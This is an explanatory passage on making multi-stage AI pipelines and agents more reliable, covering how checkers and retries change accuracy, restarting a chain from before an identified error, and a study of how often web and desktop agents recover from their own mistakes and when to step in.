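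If a stage is right 90% of the time (*a*), and the checker rejects 80% of wrong outputs (*d*) and 5% of right ones (*f*), accuracy after checking rises to 97.7%. In a chain of three such stages, the chance that all are right rises from 72.9% to 93.3%. However, 36% of the rejected outputs are right, because the stage produces far more right outputs than wrong ones. If the checker instead rejects 70% of right outputs, accuracy after checking is still 93.1%, but each stage takes 3.4 attempts on average instead of 1.1, so many runs would never finish if retries were limited.

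The formula also shows that retries are nearly useless when stage 1 is rarely right. If stage 1 answers "Payments" for the double-charge message only 2% of the time and "Cards" otherwise, the same careful checker raises its accuracy on that message to just 9%, because the checker usually lets a wrong answer through before stage 1 produces the right one.

Such a stage needs new information, preferably from outside the model. The bank can search its transaction records for two equal charges to the same shop, and a programmer can run a test on generated code. The evidence still has to match the claim. Two equal charges might be two real purchases, and ReasonDiag's false alarm about triangular numbers shows the same problem.

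When a check fails, the software can restart from the last correct output instead of from the beginning. If stage 20 of a 30-stage chain made the decisive error, restarting there takes 11 calls instead of 30. But if the software restarts too late, it keeps the error. DeFA's results suggest allowing a margin. Restarting three steps before the step DeFA identifies would rerun the step labeled as the error in at least 71.7% of the Who&When logs, compared with at least 52.7% when restarting exactly at the identified step. The software should also remove the failed attempt from the context and account for any external changes that attempt made.

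### When to step in

An agent may fix its own mistake if it continues. In *When to Intervene?* (October 2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that used websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help. In one run, an agent typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem and reopened the airline's site.

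| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent recovered from | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median steps to recovery | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

These figures suggest waiting only two or three steps for an agent to recover from an error. On desktop tasks, at least half of the recoveries happened within two steps. If an error remains after two steps, the agent's chance of ever recovering drops from 55% to at most about 38%. On web tasks, the chance drops from 33% to at most about 20% if the error remains after three steps.

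Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Partial recovery seems to help little, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because a run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors and those tasks may have been harder.

The researchers also trained a program to predict, as soon as an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. Depending on the agent's model, the program caught 59% to 75% of the errors that persisted, and roughly 70% of its warnings were correct. They did not test any interventions, so it is unknown whether acting on these warnings would help agents complete more tasks.

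Waiting makes sense only while a mistake is easy to undo and the agent still has steps left to correct it. The bank's chain meets neither condition, so the bank has to check the department and issue type before stage 3 acts.
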